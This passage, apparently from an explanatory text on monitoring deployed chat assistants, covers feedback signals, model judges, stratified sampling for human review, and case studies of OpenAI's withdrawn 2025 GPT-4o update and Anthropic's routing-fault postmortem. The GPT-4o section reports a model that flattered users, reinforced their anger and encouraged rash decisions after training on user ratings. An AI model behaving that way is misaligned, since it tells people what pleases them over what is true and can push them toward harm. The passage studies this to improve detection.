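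Small groups can disappear here too. If the developer does not list the categories in advance, the system has to discover them, and differential privacy then requires it to leave out those with very few uploads. Cheu and colleagues also plan an option to release a category only if a minimum number of devices contributed to it. If the developer lists the categories, a rare one can appear only if the developer thought of it, and the noise may be larger than its count.

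### Signs of an unhappy user

Developers also look for signs that a reply failed. Most chat assistants have buttons for rating a reply, but few users press them. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, note that people leave without reacting or give only coarse feedback on the whole reply, for example by copying it. Ratings also miss errors that users don't notice, as the measures for Gboard and Alexa did. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong, users notice 30 of the errors, and a tenth of those users press thumbs-down. A more prominent button might raise reports from three to ten, but they would still miss the 70 errors that users didn't notice.

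Some users post their complaints on public forums. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. The most common complaints concerned validity and reliability, a category that includes false statements. Such complaints can reveal kinds of failure that a company hasn't tested for, but they can't show how often a failure occurs, because nobody knows how many conversations went well. Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, so a problem that affects speakers of a small language would seldom appear in their data.

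Users also repeat or rephrase requests that failed, as Alexa's engineers found. Repeated requests are harder to interpret in chat, because someone who asks for another version of a poem may dislike the first or may like it enough to want more. An explicit correction, such as "I meant landlines", is a clearer sign of failure.

Wang and colleagues try to learn from such follow-up messages. Their system keeps only conversations that contain them, and a language model extracts rules for a better reply. For example, if a user complains that a news report on a scientific paper is too technical, one rule is to use plainer language. The model also predicts rules from the request alone, and the system measures how far the two sets of rules differ. If the difference is usually small for a type of request, the system trains an add-on to the model to answer such requests directly. If it is usually large,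 the system trains a separate critic that suggests revisions to the model's drafts.

The reasoning uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose half of all feedback is useful and half is noise, and the difference is small for 40% of the useful feedback but only 5% of the noise. Then 5/45, or 11%, of the feedback with a small difference is noise. Wang and colleagues assume that very large differences are about equally common in useful feedback and noise, so about half of the feedback with a very large difference is noise.

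This is a problem for rare failures, because the model probably could not have predicted a valid complaint about an obscure fact or an unfamiliar dialect. The system may therefore give the least weight to the most informative complaints.

Language models can also judge conversations in which the user showed no dissatisfaction. The table shows how well two such judges agreed with people. Alpha and rank correlation are both 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

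| Model's task | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the type of problem in a Reddit post or comment | Researchers' agreed labels for 200 items | 87% accuracy, alpha 0.76 |
| Score how concerning a conversation is | People's scores for 200 conversations | Rank correlation 0.84 |

In the Reddit study, researchers who labelled the posts independently agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.82, so the model matched their consensus labels nearly as closely as they matched one another. Half of the conversations in the other test came from those Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. This probably raised the correlation, since clearly different conversations are easier to rank than a random sample in which nearly all are harmless.

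Neither test measured whether replies were correct. A model can detect a complaint or a dangerous request from the text alone, but to detect a wrong birthplace it needs the correct one, either from training or from a lookup. If it lacks the same facts as the assistant, it will miss the assistant's wrong answers.

### Choosing conversations for people to review

Human reviewers can check facts, but they can read only a tiny share of conversations. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations in a week, and 2% look suspicious because of a bad rating, a correction or a low score from a model. The assistant's reply fails in 30% of the suspicious conversations and 1% of the others, which is 1.58% overall, or 15,800 conversations. The developers don't know these failure rates and can review only 1,000 conversations.

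A random sample would include about 16 failures, which is too few to study in detail. The developers could instead review 500 suspicious conversations and 500 others. They would find about 150 failures among the suspicious ones and five among the others. The raw rate, 155 in 1,000, greatly overstates the problem because suspicious conversations are half of the sample but only 2% of use. To correct this, they weight each group by its true share of conversations:

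failure rate = 0.02 × 150/500 + 0.98 × 5/500 = 1.58%.

This is a stratified estimate, with the groups as strata. Each failure in the sample represents 40 conversations if it came from the suspicious group and 1,960 if it came from the others, so one more failure among the others would raise the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points. As a result, this sample gives a slightly less precise overall rate than a random one, even though it contains ten times as many failures.

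| Suspicious conversations reviewed | Others reviewed | Failures found | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (random sample) | 980 | 16 | 0.77 |
| 86 | 914 | 35 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 500 | 155 | 0.86 |

In this example, the middle row gives the most precise estimate possible with 1,000 reviews. Developers who want to track the rate from week to week should stay close to that row's number of suspicious conversations, and those who want examples to learn from should review a larger number.

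They should not skip the other conversations, which contain 9,800 of the 15,800 failures. If reviewers found no failures among 500 of them, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, or nearly 5,900 failures a week. Reviewers' mistakes matter most in this group. If they wrongly marked 1% of good replies as failures, the overall estimate would rise from 1.58% to about 2.6%.

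Developers can also treat a small language or a specialised subject as a separate stratum if they already suspect a problem there and can identify the conversations that involve it.

### An update that users rated well

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions.

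The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who trialled it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and gave more weight to the favourable results. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday.

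Detection took about two days because the failure was common and easy to see. A random sample of conversations would probably have contained many examples, but reviewers would have flagged them only if they counted flattery as a fault. Grouping conversations by request, as Clio does, might have shown nothing unusual, because the fault was in the replies.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. So ratings probably contributed to the fault, and favourable reactions in the trial then helped to hide it. In response, OpenAI planned tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for users, and decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the measurements looked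 good.

### Faults that affected some servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a problem that was much harder to detect. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, where they got worse replies. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

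Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August, when Anthropic changed the software that selects each token of a reply. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the program miss the most probable token.

Some users reported worse replies while others saw no change, partly because the routing tended to send a person's later requests to the same kind of server. Anthropic's tests did not show the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company knew that online complaints were increasing, but it did not immediately connect a surge on 29 August with that day's routine change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they had few examples to investigate.

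Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and took until the middle of the month to apply the fix everywhere. It also reversed the changes behind the other faults. It promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

These faults depended mainly on which server or software handled a request, not on whether the request was rare. But the routing error, like a failure on a rare dialect, was hard to find because it affected too few requests to change the overall rate of bad replies much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error raised the share of bad replies from 5% to 15% in the 0.8% of requests it affected. The overall share would rise only to 5.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would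 have needed to review about 1.2 million replies from before the error and as many from after it. Comparing types of server would have required only about 140 replies from each. Engineers can make that comparison only if they have a record of which server produced each reply and think to check for differences between servers.
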